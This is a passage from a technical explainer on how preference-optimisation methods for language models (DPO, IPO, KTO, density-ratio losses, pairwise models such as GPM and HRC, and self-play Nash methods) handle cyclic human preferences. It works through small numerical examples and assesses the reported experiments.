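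If every annotator prefers y to y', the log-odds are infinite, so the KL penalty fails to keep the policy close to the reference model and the best policy never produces y', no matter how large τ is.

Small samples make this common. If the true preference is 80%, three annotators will all choose y1 about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). Azar and colleagues suggest that ordinary RLHF is less vulnerable in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which keeps its scores finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection.

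#### The IPO solution

Identity Preference Optimization (IPO) sets Ψ(q) = q, so the objective becomes the average win rate against μ minus the KL penalty. Writing P(y ≻ μ) for that win rate, the best policy is

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ μ)/τ) / Z

where Z again makes the probabilities add up to 1. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so IPO can change the relative odds of two responses by a factor of at most exp(1/τ). Suppose there are only two responses, μ and the reference are uniform, and everyone prefers y1. The win rates are 75% and 25%, because half of the draws from μ match a response with itself, which counts as half a win. IPO produces y1 62% of the time at τ = 1 and 99.3% at τ = 0.1. DPO produces it 100% of the time in both cases.

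Training needs a loss that uses labels, since nobody knows the win rates. Let h(y, y') be log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − log[π(y')/π_ref(y')]. For the best policy, h(y, y') equals [P(y ≻ μ) − P(y' ≻ μ)]/τ. Azar and colleagues show that minimising the average of

(h(y, y') − I/τ)²

leads to the same policy, where I is 1 if the annotator chose y and 0 otherwise. This is surprising, because for a given pair the average of I is P(y ≻ y'), not a difference between two win rates. The proof expands the square and uses the fact that h is one term for y minus one term for y'. Each term multiplies labels averaged over every possible opponent, and those averages are the win rates. Thus the derivation itself depends on h having a separate part for each response.

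Each record counts twice, once in each order. Adding the two squares gives the practical loss, apart from a constant:

(h(y_w, y_l) − 1/(2τ))²

At τ = 0.1, the loss pulls every gap towards 5. If 80% of annotators prefer one of two responses, the opposing labels partly cancel and the gap settles at 3.

#### IPO on cyclic preferences

IPO has a unique answer for any preferences, provided that μ and the reference policy cover the same responses. In the symmetric cycle with uniform μ, every win rate is 50%, so the answer is the reference policy. In the three-response example, the win rates are 56.7% for y1, 41.7% for y2 and 51.7% for y3. (They are closer to 50% than the averages in the account of DPO because μ can now draw the same response twice.)

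With a uniform reference and τ = 0.1, the policy depends on the comparison data as follows.

| Comparison data | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ uniform | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| μ = 45% y1, 10% y2, 45% y3 | 32% | 12% | 56% |
| y1 and y2 never compared, other pairs equally often | 12% | 55% | 33% |

y1 owes its lead in the first row to its 80% win rate against y2. It has a higher average than y3 only if μ draws y2 more than two-ninths of the time. In the last row, developers have not drawn the two responses in each pair independently from μ, so the formula no longer applies. The squared loss still has a minimum, and y1 and y2 trade places exactly.

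IPO therefore doesn't assume the Bradley–Terry model, but it does give each response a single score, the average win rate. That score isn't a failed attempt to reproduce every pairwise preference, as DPO's is. It is a meaningful quantity even when preferences cycle. Nor is it a fault that the policy gives each response one probability, since every policy does, including a Nash policy. The limitation is that IPO optimises against fixed opponents. A policy that always gives y3 beats the policy in the first row in 55% of comparisons. (Drawing the opponents from the current policy during training changes what IPO aims at.)

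#### Small tests by Azar and colleagues

The experiments in the IPO paper use three or four abstract actions and no language model. In one experiment, the data contain a single label for each of three pairs, and these labels rank the actions. DPO converged to always choosing the top action for every value of τ that the researchers tried, while IPO stayed close to the reference policy when τ was large.

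Azar and colleagues note that three such labels could also form a cycle, but set aside that case, which can be worked out by hand. Widening one gap in favour of its label narrows another, so both losses are lowest when all the gaps are zero. DPO then returns the reference policy and no longer overfits.

Another test has four actions. The first three form a cycle with preferences of 99%, 75% and 75%, and the fourth beats each of them 75% of the time. Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1 IPO favours the fourth action and DPO favours the first. They attribute DPO's result to the first action's 99% win rate against the second.

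The result for IPO follows from the win rates against evenly drawn opponents, which are 69% for the fourth action and 50% for the first. But DPO also ranks responses by average win rate when sampling is even. Solving its equations for these preferences gives the fourth action an implicit reward 0.85 higher than the first's, so at τ = 0.1 DPO should choose the fourth more than 99.9% of the time. The reported result might come from an uneven sample of pairs, and it isn't good evidence that IPO and DPO choose different winners from cyclic preferences.

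### KTO and unpaired examples

In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose a loss that doesn't need pairs of responses. Each training example is a single response labeled desirable or undesirable. KTO stands for Kahneman–Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people value gains and losses relative to a reference point.

KTO starts from the logarithm of π(y)/π_ref(y), subtracts a reference point z0, and multiplies the result by β to get u. The reference point is the KL divergence between the policy and the reference policy. *SLIME* (2026) writes out the loss for each example:

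- λ_D × (1 − σ(u)) if the response is desirable
- λ_U × σ(u) if it is undesirable

The weights λ_D and λ_U let developers correct for having many more examples of one sort than the other.

Ethayarajh and colleagues describe KTO as maximising the utility of responses instead of the likelihood of preferences. That utility is a function of u, which depends on one response at a time, apart from the shared reference point. Because KTO never compares two responses, it cannot represent that y1 beats y2 but loses to y3.

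#### What KTO learns from split pairs

Developers can turn a preference dataset into KTO data by labelling every chosen response desirable and every rejected one undesirable. If a share g of a response's labels are desirable and both weights are 1, its average loss is

g × (1 − σ(u)) + (1 − g) × σ(u) = g + (1 − 2g) × σ(u)

Raising u reduces the loss when g is above one half and increases it when g is below. KTO therefore sorts responses by whether they win more than half of their comparisons. In the three-response example with even sampling, only y2 wins less than half, so raising y1 and y3 and lowering y2 reduces the loss. If undesirable examples have a weight one-third higher than desirable ones, the threshold rises to 57%, above y3's win rate of 52.5%, so lowering y3 also reduces the loss.

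In the symmetric cycle, every response wins exactly half of its comparisons. The average loss is then one half for every policy, so the data give no reason to prefer one policy over another.

Splitting the pairs discards the information about which response beat which. Two populations show how much this can matter:

| Population | P(y1 ≻ y2) | P(y2 ≻ y3) | P(y3 ≻ y1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-response example | 80% | 55% | 60% |
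| DPO's fit to it | 65% | 40% | 45% |

The first population has a Condorcet cycle, while the second follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, with the order y1, y3, y2. Each response wins equally often in both, so even sampling produces the same desirable and undesirable examples. A method trained only on these examples cannot distinguish the two populations, whatever loss it uses. The symmetric cycle also produces the same examples as a population that is evenly divided on every pair.

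Some datasets record users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down on individual responses instead of comparisons between them. Each response then has an approval rate, and approval rates always put responses in an order. If the same users saw the responses in pairs, they might still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, but we could not detect this from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data.

The experiments suggest that losing the pairs does little harm to performance on ordinary benchmarks. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO matched or exceeded DPO in models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters, even when it used the same preference data split into single examples. They also tried an offline version of PPO with a reward of +1 for every chosen response and −1 for every rejected one, which did as well as DPO on every model except Llama-30B. These results are less informative about cycles, because a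 dataset with one pair per prompt has no cycles that splitting could remove.

### Density-ratio losses

Higuchi and Suzuki (2025) claim to do without a preference model in *Direct Density Ratio Optimization*. They prove that their method, DDRO, converges to the "true preferred distribution" as the data grow, "regardless of the underlying preference structure". How this result applies to cyclic preferences depends on that distribution.

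Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment*, spell out the method and propose a successor, RDRO. Let p⁺ be the distribution of responses labelled as preferred and p⁻ the distribution of those labelled as not preferred. DDRO assumes that the reference policy is a mixture of the two:

π_ref(y) = α p⁺(y) + (1 − α) p⁻(y)

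The ratio p⁻/p⁺ is then a function of π_ref/p⁺. DDRO replaces p⁺ with the policy π and trains π until the resulting ratio matches the one in the data. The ideal solution is π = p⁺.

So the "true preferred distribution" is the distribution of chosen responses. If annotators in the three-response example compare all pairs equally often, 40% of the chosen responses are y1, 25% are y2 and 35% are y3. DDRO's target is the policy with those probabilities. This target exists whether or not preferences cycle, so the proof needs no preference model. But the two populations in the table above have the same p⁺ and p⁻, so DDRO has the same target for both. A policy that always gives y1 beats that target in 54% of comparisons.

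The target can also be a modest improvement on the reference. If the reference policy generates both responses in each pair, half of its responses are chosen and half are rejected. The mixture assumption then holds with α = 1/2, so p⁺ is at most twice the reference probability. A response that the reference policy produces one time in a thousand makes up at most two in a thousand of the chosen responses, even if it beats every other response.

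With unlimited data, ordinary fine-tuning on the chosen responses also converges to p⁺, because it maximises their likelihood. Convergence to p⁺ therefore does not show that a method has learned more about preferences than imitation would. Also, p⁺ is not always a good target. In the Olmo 3 experiment, fine-tuning on the chosen responses alone made the model worse.

In practice, DDRO training also becomes unstable when a response appears only among the rejected ones, because p⁻/p⁺ is then infinite. Higuchi and Suzuki stabilise training by applying another function to the loss, but Takahashi and colleagues point out that the convergence guarantee doesn't cover the altered loss.

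RDRO instead fits p⁺/π_ref, which can't exceed 1/α. This bounds the weight on each example and restores the guarantee, as long as the mixture assumption holds with the same α for every prompt. Takahashi and colleagues also use α to control how far the policy may move from the reference. The two roles can conflict. If half of the reference policy's responses are preferred, a developer who sets α to 0.1 to allow larger changes loses the guarantee of reaching p⁺.

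## Models that score pairs of responses

To store a preference cycle, a model needs a function of two responses, which can hold an independent number for each pair.

### Networks that read both responses

A pairwise preference network reads the prompt and two responses as one text and outputs the probability that annotators prefer the first response. The reward network that Mistral uses to rank pairs for DPO works this way. PairRM (2023) does too, joining the three texts with separators and making its prediction from the last token. Munos and colleagues instead gave a language model a text with two summaries, asked which was better, and took the preference from the model's output for a single token. These designs don't require the predictions for different pairs to agree with one ranking, so the predictions can form a cycle.

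Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, point out two drawbacks of pairwise networks. The first is that they need more computation. A reward model runs once for each response, but a pairwise network has to run once for every pair, which means 10 runs for five responses and 4,950 for 100. This matters when developers sample many responses and keep the best.

The other drawback is order bias. Language models process text from left to right, so swapping the two responses can change the output. For example, a network might give y1 a 70% chance of being preferred when y1 comes first, but only 60% when y2 comes first. Developers shuffle the order during training to reduce this, but Zhang and colleagues report that the outputs remain highly asymmetric.

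Order bias can produce a false cycle. If three responses are equally good and the network gives a higher score to whichever comes first, it will rank y1 above y2, y2 above y3 and y3 above y1 when the pairs are entered as (y1, y2), (y2, y3) and (y3, y1). Averaging the log-odds from both orders removes the bias but doubles the number of runs.

### The General Preference Model

The General Preference Model (GPM) by Zhang and colleagues avoids both problems. It reads each response once and turns it into a vector, a list of numbers. A fixed formula then gives the log-odds for any pair from their two vectors. In the simplest case, y has the vector (a, b), y' has the vector (a', b'), and the formula is

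L(y, y') = ab' − ba'

Swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, a property called skew-symmetry, so the prediction doesn't depend on their order. If the second number is 1 for every response, the formula reduces to a − a', the difference between two rewards, so the Bradley–Terry model is a special case.

Geometrically, the formula equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the counterclockwise angle from y to y'. So y beats y' whenever y' lies less than half a turn counterclockwise from y.

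Suppose the vectors of y1, y2 and y3 have length 1 and point at 0°, 120° and 240°. The angle from each vector to the next is 120°, including from y3 back to y1. Each response therefore beats the next with log-odds of sin 120° = 0.866, a 70% preference. Shortening the vectors to length 0.894 gives the symmetric cycle, with preferences of two-thirds.

Vectors of different lengths can reproduce the three-response example exactly:

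| Response | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| y1 | 1 | 0 |
| y2 | 0 | 1.386 |
| y3 | −0.145 | −0.405 |

For y1 and y2, the formula gives 1 × 1.386 − 0 × 0 = 1.386. For y2 and y3, it gives 0 × (−0.405) − 1.386 × (−0.145) = 0.201. For y3 and y1, it gives (−0.145) × 0 − (−0.405) × 1 = 0.405. These are the log-odds of 80%, 55% and 60%.

The full model uses longer vectors. It splits each one into pairs of numbers, applies the formula to each pair, and adds up the results. A layer on top of a language model produces the vector from the prompt and the response, and a second layer sets the weight of each pair of numbers from the prompt alone. Scoring 100 responses takes 100 runs of the language model. The formula still has to be applied to 4,950 pairs of responses, but each takes only a few multiplications.

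The implementation also fixes the length of every vector at 1 to keep the log-odds within bounds. The smallest version of the model, which uses two numbers per response, can then represent a cycle of three only if each log-odds is smaller than the sum of the other two. The three-response example doesn't meet this condition, because 1.386 is more than 0.201 + 0.405. Four numbers per response are enough to represent it.

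#### How much the vectors can store

Zhang and colleagues prove that, for any n responses and any log-odds between them, giving each response a vector of 2n numbers is enough to reproduce every log-odds exactly. Their proof splits each vector into two lists of n numbers. The first list has a 1 in the response's own position and zeros elsewhere. The second contains half the log-odds of every other response against it. For any two responses, the formula takes half of their log-odds from each one's second list and combines the halves into the full value.

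In this construction, the vectors are just a table of all the comparisons. The theorem guarantees that the model has enough capacity, but not that it will learn the right vectors or predict preferences for new responses.

Vectors with fewer dimensions give a compromise between a reward and a full table of pairwise probabilities. For ten responses, Bradley–Terry can set only nine of the 45 probabilities independently. If the vectors can have any length, the GPM can set 17 with two dimensions and 44 with eight, the most used in the experiments.

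#### The blade-chest model

The idea predates its use in language models. In 2016, Chen and Joachims proposed the blade-chest model, which predicts the results of matches and other comparisons by giving each player two vectors, a blade and a chest. *Modelling intransitivity in pairwise comparisons with application to baseball data* (2021) explains that a player has an advantage when its blade is close to the opponent's chest and its own chest is far from the opponent's blade. Rock-paper-scissors needs only two dimensions, with rock's blade placed at scissors' chest, scissors' blade at paper's chest, and paper's blade at rock's chest.

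One version of the model multiplies blades by chests instead of measuring distances. Its formula is the same as the GPM's, with a as the blade and b as the chest. *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) gives a form with a separate strength score for each player, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry model when all blades and chests are zero. According to the paper, high-dimensional versions are hard to fit because the loss isn't convex.

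*General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces skew-symmetric preferences further back to extensions of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, the classical theory in which each option has a single value. The GPM mainly adds a language model that computes the vectors from text, so it can score responses that nobody has compared.

#### Accuracy on cyclic and ordinary preferences

To test the model on cycles, Zhang and colleagues built four datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They looked for sets of three responses that form a cycle when the criterion changes from pair to pair. For instance, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. Each dataset has between 216 and 363 examples.

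The GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in all four, while a Bradley–Terry model with the same base network scored 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%. A reward can correctly predict at most two out of three preferences, or 66.7%, on complete cycles of this kind.

This confirms that the GPM can learn cycles, but the test is easy. Every example is cyclic by construction, the models trained for 50 passes over the data, and the test pairs were held out from the same dataset as the training pairs. The cycles also depend on changing the criterion, so they are not evidence that annotators' preferences cycle.

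For ordinary preferences, Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 pairs from the Skywork collection and tested them on RewardBench, which covers chat, safety and reasoning. With Gemma-2B as the base model, the best GPM scored 82.3% and the Bradley–Terry model scored 74.9%. With Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 91.9% and 90.6%.

The ability to represent cycles can't directly explain these gains, because each RewardBench comparison has one chosen and one rejected response, and a reward function could in principle get every answer right. The larger gain also seems due in large part to a weak baseline. When Huang and colleagues, whose own model is described next, retrained the models on the Skywork data, the Bradley–Terry model based on Gemma-2B scored 79.8% and the better of two GPMs scored 81.0%.

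### Separating the ranking from the cycle

Okahara and colleagues criticise models like the GPM for encoding cycles only implicitly, since the same vectors have to represent both a ranking and any cycles. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that this can prevent the GPM from representing a cycle together with a response that beats every response in the cycle.

With two numbers per response, the GPM can't represent the earlier example from Liu and colleagues, in which a fourth response is a Condorcet winner above a cycle of three. A response beats only those that lie within half a turn counterclockwise from it, and the members of a cycle never all fit within half a turn. With four numbers per response, the GPM can represent the example by using one pair for the cycle and the other for the fourth response's lead.

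Huang and colleagues also claim that, however long the vectors are, there is some cycle for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member. Their proof doesn't establish this. It shows that no new vector can beat every member when a simple cycle is copied into every pair of numbers, but the same preferences would fit into one pair, leaving the others free to represent such a response.

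The claim does hold for other cycles if the model must reproduce the preferences exactly. Suppose five responses form a ring in which each beats the next two by the same margin. Representing these preferences takes at least four numbers per response. If each response's vector has only four numbers, any new response's log-odds against the five add up to zero, so it can't beat them all.

The Hybrid Reward-Cyclic (HRC) model adds a reward to the GPM formula:

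L(y, y') = [r(y) − r(y')] + cyclic score(y, y')

If the cyclic score always lies between −1 and 1, a response whose reward is 2 higher than the others' has log-odds of at least 1 of beating each of them. It therefore wins at least 73% of the vote against each, whatever cycle the others form. The added reward has the same effect as the strength score in the blade-chest model.

Calling the two parts "ranking" and "cycle" is accurate only if the vectors average to zero. Otherwise the second part favours some responses overall and so contains some of the ranking. In one trained model, Huang and colleagues found an average of (0.13, −0.51), which is far from zero for vectors of length 1. They acknowledge that the cyclic part may have learned some of the ranking.

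#### Tests of the hybrid model

Huang and colleagues built another artificial dataset from UltraFeedback, with a cycle of three responses and a fourth that beats them all. The models first learned to recognise the fourth response, which raised their accuracy from about 50% to 75%. The hybrid and a GPM with four numbers per response then learned the cycle, but a GPM with two numbers did not. The hybrid learned to recognise the fourth response sooner than the four-number GPM and reached a higher final accuracy.

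They also trained all the models on the ordinary Skywork pairs and tested them on RewardBench 2, where a model must pick the best of four responses.

| Model | Gemma-2B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| GPM, two numbers | 55.3% | 70.1% |
| GPM, four numbers | 56.4% | 69.7% |
| HRC, two numbers and a reward | 57.6% | 71.0% |
| HRC, four numbers and a reward | 57.1% | 70.7% |

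The hybrid leads the best alternative by about one point. Changes to its design change its score by a similar amount. For example, removing the length limit from the Llama version with four numbers raised its score from 70.7% to 71.3%.

Huang and colleagues highlight the part of the benchmark where several answers are equally correct. The percentages there match a set of 102 questions, so the hybrid leads Bradley–Terry by two questions with Gemma and one with Llama.

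#### Training a policy with the hybrid model

Huang and colleagues train a policy with a loop called Dynamic Self-Play Preference Optimization (DSPPO). In each of three rounds, the policy writes five responses to every prompt, and the hybrid model estimates each response's average win rate against the five. Training then makes responses with a win rate above 50% more likely and those below 50% less likely.

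The loop changes the weights on the two parts of the model from round to round. In round t, it multiplies the reward difference by 1 + λ/√t and the cyclic score by 1 − λ/√t. The main experiments use λ = 1:

| Round | Weight on reward | Weight on cyclic score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 1.71 | 0.29 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.42 |

The policy is meant to learn general quality first and finer, possibly cyclic preferences later. The next table gives win rates for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy after three rounds of training with each kind of preference model. The first three rows use SPPO, a similar self-play loop with fixed weights. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates include a correction for response length.

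| Preference model and loop | AlpacaEval 2, Gemma judge | Arena-Hard, Gemma judge | AlpacaEval 2, Llama judge | Arena-Hard, Llama judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, SPPO | 40.1% | 40.9% | 40.6% | 43.7% |
| GPM, SPPO | 40.3% | 42.1% | 41.1% | 41.2% |
| HRC, SPPO | 43.0% | 43.6% | 40.6% | 44.6% |
| HRC, DSPPO | 44.8% | 46.8% | 41.9% | 44.7% |

("Judge" here means the base network of the preference model used in training. GPT models did the final scoring.)

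The hybrid with DSPPO ranks first in every column, by a clear margin with the Gemma judge and a small one with the Llama judge. On MT-Bench, the Llama-judge version scored 7.86 out of 10, lower than the Bradley–Terry version (7.99) and the untrained policy (8.07).

### Whether the gains come from cyclic preferences

Cyclic data appear only in the artificial tests. The preference models that produced the benchmark results were trained on ordinary Skywork pairs, and neither Zhang and colleagues nor Huang and colleagues report finding cycles in those pairs.

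The DSPPO results suggest that much of the gain comes from something other than the cyclic score. In the first round, the cyclic score has no weight, so the policy learns only from the hybrid's reward. With the Gemma judge, that policy had a 40.3% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 37.4% for the Bradley–Terry version after one round. Doubling the reward makes the training signal stronger, which might explain the difference. The reward might also be better because the hybrid learned it alongside the cyclic score.

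Huang and colleagues also tried reversing the schedule with the Llama judge. At λ = −1, in the first round the policy learns only from the cyclic score, and its final win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 38.7%. Fixed weights gave 40.6%, and λ = 1 gave 41.9%. Among schedules with λ between −1 and 1, the loop worked best when the cyclic score counted least.

Another possible source of gains is a preference for longer responses. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, after three rounds of training, the policy trained with a small GPM beat GPT-4-turbo's answers 48.3% of the time, compared with 44.2% for the policy trained with a Bradley–Terry model. But the GPM policy's responses were 20% longer, and after a correction for length it scored 37.7%, compared with 42.2% for the Bradley–Terry policy.

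Pairwise models may still be better judges for other reasons, such as more freedom to fit the data. The experiments don't separate that advantage from the ability to represent cycles. A more direct test would use repeated human judgments of at least three responses per prompt and check whether the GPM or the hybrid does better on prompts where those judgments form a cycle.

### Recording a cycle and responding to one

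A pairwise model can represent a cycle in which annotators prefer y1 to y2, y2 to y3 and y3 to y1. A policy's probabilities and its implicit rewards each rank the responses in a single order, so neither can represent this cycle.

The same language model can still represent a cycle when someone gives it two responses and asks which is better, because its answer then depends on both, as in the network that Munos and colleagues used. The cycle would appear in its answers to these comparison prompts, not in its probabilities for y1, y2 and y3.

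Training can take account of a cycle that a pairwise model has recorded. Zhang and colleagues propose a method that averages the GPM's log-odds for each response over opponents drawn from the current policy, then makes responses with higher averages more likely. This reduces the pairwise model's output to one number per response, but the numbers change with the policy.

| Current policy (y1 / y2 / y3) | Average for y1 | Average for y2 | Average for y3 |
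|---|---|---|---|
| 33% / 33% / 33% | 0.33 | −0.40 | 0.07 |
| 70% / 5% / 25% | −0.03 | −0.92 | 0.27 |

These are the averages for the three-response example. In the first row, they equal the rewards from the least-squares split, so the first training step is the same as with an ordinary reward model. Once the policy mostly produces y1, y3 has the highest average because it beats y1, whereas y1 would still score highest under a fixed reward.

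Standard DPO has no pairwise model to compare responses as the policy changes. For DPO to respond to a preference cycle, there has to be a record of the cycle outside the policy, for instance in a pairwise model that labels new responses during training.

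## Training a policy against itself on pairwise preferences

Standard DPO learns one fixed set of implicit rewards, and offline IPO optimises against a fixed set of opponents. Self-play methods compare the policy's own responses with each other, so the opponents change as the policy does. These methods are designed to find the Nash policy, which no other policy beats more than half the time.

### The preference game

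In the preference game, two players each submit a policy. Each policy produces one response to the prompt, and the player whose response a random annotator prefers wins. Write P(π ≻ π') for the chance that π wins against π'. Munos and colleagues look for the policy with the best win rate against its worst possible opponent:

max over π of [min over π' of P(π ≻ π')]

Both players have the same options, so neither can guarantee more than half the wins. Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that each can guarantee half when there are finitely many responses. A Nash policy, also called a von Neumann winner, therefore exists whether or not preferences cycle.

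These are the win rates in the three-response example:

| | Against y1 | Against y2 | Against y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 | 50% | 80% | 40% |
| y2 | 20% | 50% | 55% |
| y3 | 60% | 45% | 50% |

Every response loses to one of the others, so a player who always gives the same one will lose to an opponent who knows this. The player has to mix. Let p1, p2 and p3 be the probabilities of the three responses. At equilibrium no response may beat the mixture more than half the time. The mixture wins exactly half its games against itself, so every response that it uses must win exactly half. The amounts by which each response's win rate exceeds one half are then all zero:

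- for y1: 0.30 p2 − 0.10 p3 = 0
- for y2: −0.30 p1 + 0.05 p3 = 0
- for y3: 0.10 p1 − 0.05 p2 = 0

The equation for y1 gives p3 = 3 p2, and the equation for y3 gives p2 = 2 p1. The probabilities are in the ratio 1 : 2 : 6, so the Nash policy produces y1 with probability 1/9, y2 with 2/9 and y3 with 6/9.

Each response's share is proportional to the majority margin between the other two. The largest margin, 30 points, is between y1 and y2, so y3 gets the largest share. Only y2 beats y3, and only narrowly, while an opponent that relies on y2 loses heavily to y1.

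With even sampling and a uniform reference, DPO favours y1 and loses to a policy that always gives y3. Because the Nash policy is an equilibrium, no policy beats it in more than 50% of comparisons, but it isn't guaranteed to beat other policies. It only ties with DPO's policy, because each response wins exactly half its comparisons with the Nash policy, and so does any mixture of them.

Unlike DPO's choice between y1 and y3, the solution also doesn't depend on how often annotators compared each pair, as long as there are enough comparisons to know all three probabilities.

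#### When the Nash policy is a single response

Liu and colleagues prove that, without ties, always giving a single response is an equilibrium exactly when that response is a Condorcet winner, and that it is then the only equilibrium. If always giving y is an equilibrium, no other response beats y more than half the time, so without ties y beats every other response more than half the time. Conversely, a Condorcet winner wins more than half its comparisons with any policy that ever gives another response, so no such policy can be an equilibrium.

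A cycle in the preferences doesn't always make the Nash policy mix responses. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a fourth response beats all three in the cycle, so the Nash policy always gives the fourth.

The Nash policy can also differ from DPO's when there is no cycle. In the earlier example where A is the Condorcet winner but B has the highest average win rate, the Nash policy always gives A, while DPO mostly gives B.

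### One round of self-play

Nobody can solve these equations for a real language model, which has far too many possible responses. Self-play approaches the solution in rounds:

1. Sample several responses to a prompt from the current policy, π_t.
2. Have a judge, usually a pairwise preference model, compare them with each other.
3. Average each response's results to estimate P(y ≻ π_t), its win rate against the current policy.
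4. Change the response's log-probability by η[P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2], then rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

The step size η sets how fast the policy changes. Written as one formula, the update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π_t))

Game theorists know this as multiplicative weights, or Hedge.

In the three-response example, suppose the policy starts uniform and η = 10, a large step that keeps the arithmetic short. The win rates are 56.7% for y1, 41.7% for y2 and 51.7% for y3. The log-probabilities therefore change by 0.67, −0.83 and 0.17, and after rescaling, the policy assigns 55% to y1, 12% to y2 and 33% to y3.

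So far, an ordinary reward model with the win rates as rewards would do the same. But against the new policy, the win rates of y1, y2 and y3 are 50.3%, 35.3% and 54.9%, so y3 now has the highest. y1 led earlier because it beats y2, which the new policy rarely produces.

Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe self-play as training on a reward that depends on the policy. Each round gives every response a single score, so no round can represent a cycle of preferences. Self-play handles the cycle over many rounds because the scores change with the opponent.

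### Why the policy can go round in circles

Continuing the same calculation gives the following policies.

| Round | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 2% | 48% |
| 8 | 0% | 1% | 99% |
| 17 | 0% | 47% | 53% |
| 21 | 1% | 86% | 13% |
| 23 | 66% | 31% | 3% |

The policy never settles. It moves towards y1, then y3, which beats y1, then y2, which beats y3, and then back to y1. Stopping at the wrong moment can leave a very poor policy. For example, y1 beats the policy from round 21 in 74% of comparisons.

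Smaller steps slow this down but don't cure it. In this example, each update changes the KL divergence of the Nash policy from the current one by

log Σ π_t(y) exp(η[P(y ≻ π_t) − 1/2])

The average of the exponent is zero, because the policy wins half its games against itself. The logarithm of the average of an exponential is never less than the average of the exponent, so the divergence can't fall. The policy therefore moves away from the equilibrium at any step size, unless it starts there.

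#### Averaging over rounds

The average of the policies from rounds 0 to 22 gives y1 a probability of 9%, y2 25% and y3 66%. This is close to the Nash policy's 11%, 22% and 67%, and no response beats the average policy in more than 51% of comparisons.

Adding up the updates explains why. After T rounds, the adjustments to a response, before rescaling, total

ηT × [P(y ≻ average policy) − 1/2]

If a response kept beating the average policy by a fixed margin, its total margin over T rounds would grow in proportion to T. With small steps, the policy would soon produce almost nothing but that response, which can't beat itself. With n responses, a uniform starting policy and step size η, any response's margin over the average policy is at most ln(n)/(ηT) + η/8. If η is proportional to 1/√T, this bound also shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

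Swamy and colleagues use this principle in an algorithm called Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO). Earlier algorithms trained two policies against each other, which takes more memory and can be unstable. They prove that a single policy trained against itself is enough. Because the game is symmetric, two players who start with the same policy receive the same losses, make the same updates and stay identical. The average policy then approaches the equilibrium under any learning rule whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight (vanishing regret). When one policy clearly beats all others, the convergence rate over T rounds improves from about 1/√T to about 1/T.

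In one of their experiments, they trained a simulated four-legged robot on circular preferences, in which each end position loses to positions in the slice of the plane just ahead of it. During training, the robot's final position circled the origin repeatedly. No single policy was an equilibrium, but together the policies covered the circle much as the equilibrium would.

Using the average policy with a language model means choosing one of the past policies at random for each response. Developers would have to store them all, so Munos and colleagues wanted a method whose latest policy converges.

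### How a penalty makes the latest policy converge

The usual remedy is to charge each player for departing from the reference policy. A player's payoff becomes

P(π ≻ π') − τ KL(π ‖ π_ref) + τ KL(π' ‖ π_ref)

Munos and colleagues prove that this regularised game has exactly one equilibrium. It satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ)

This is the formula for the IPO policy, with the fixed comparison distribution μ replaced by the policy itself. With a uniform reference, it gives these policies in the three-response example:

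| Policy | y1 | y2 | y3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline IPO, uniform μ, τ = 0.1 | 55% | 12% | 33% |
| Regularised equilibrium, τ = 0.1 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| Regularised equilibrium, τ = 0.01 | 14% | 19% | 67% |
| Nash policy, no penalty | 11% | 22% | 67% |

The penalty makes the equilibrium policy possible to beat. For τ = 0.1, always giving y3 beats it in 53% of comparisons. It is unbeatable only in a game that also penalizes the opponent for moving away from the reference policy.

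In return, the penalty stops the circling. Each update also moves the log-probabilities a fraction ητ of the way back towards the reference, so the effect of old opponents fades. With small enough steps, the policy spirals inwards.

Nash-MD, the algorithm of Munos and colleagues, changes the opponent as well. (MD stands for mirror descent, the family of optimisation methods that it belongs to.) The opponent is a geometric mixture of the current policy and the reference:

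opponent(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ητ) × π_ref(y)^(ητ)

Each response's probability under the new policy is its probability under this mixture, multiplied by exp(η × the response's win rate against the mixture) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. Munos and colleagues prove that, with a suitable schedule of decreasing step sizes, the KL divergence of the regularised equilibrium from the policy after T rounds is at most 8/[τ²(T + 1)].

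Training against the current policy instead also converges under the penalty, but its speed depends on the smallest probability in the reference policy, which is tiny for a language model. The Nash-MD bound doesn't depend on that probability, but it is too loose to be much use for predicting real training runs. At τ = 0.1, the bound guarantees a divergence of 0.01 only after about 80,000 rounds.

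### Turning the update into a training loss

The update formula adjusts every response separately, but training a network requires a loss. The published methods differ mainly in how they obtain one.

SPO uses each win rate as the reward in a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that such algorithms are hard to run stably on large language models, and they propose a regression instead. Their method, SPPO, has almost the same full name as SPO, but the two groups worked independently.

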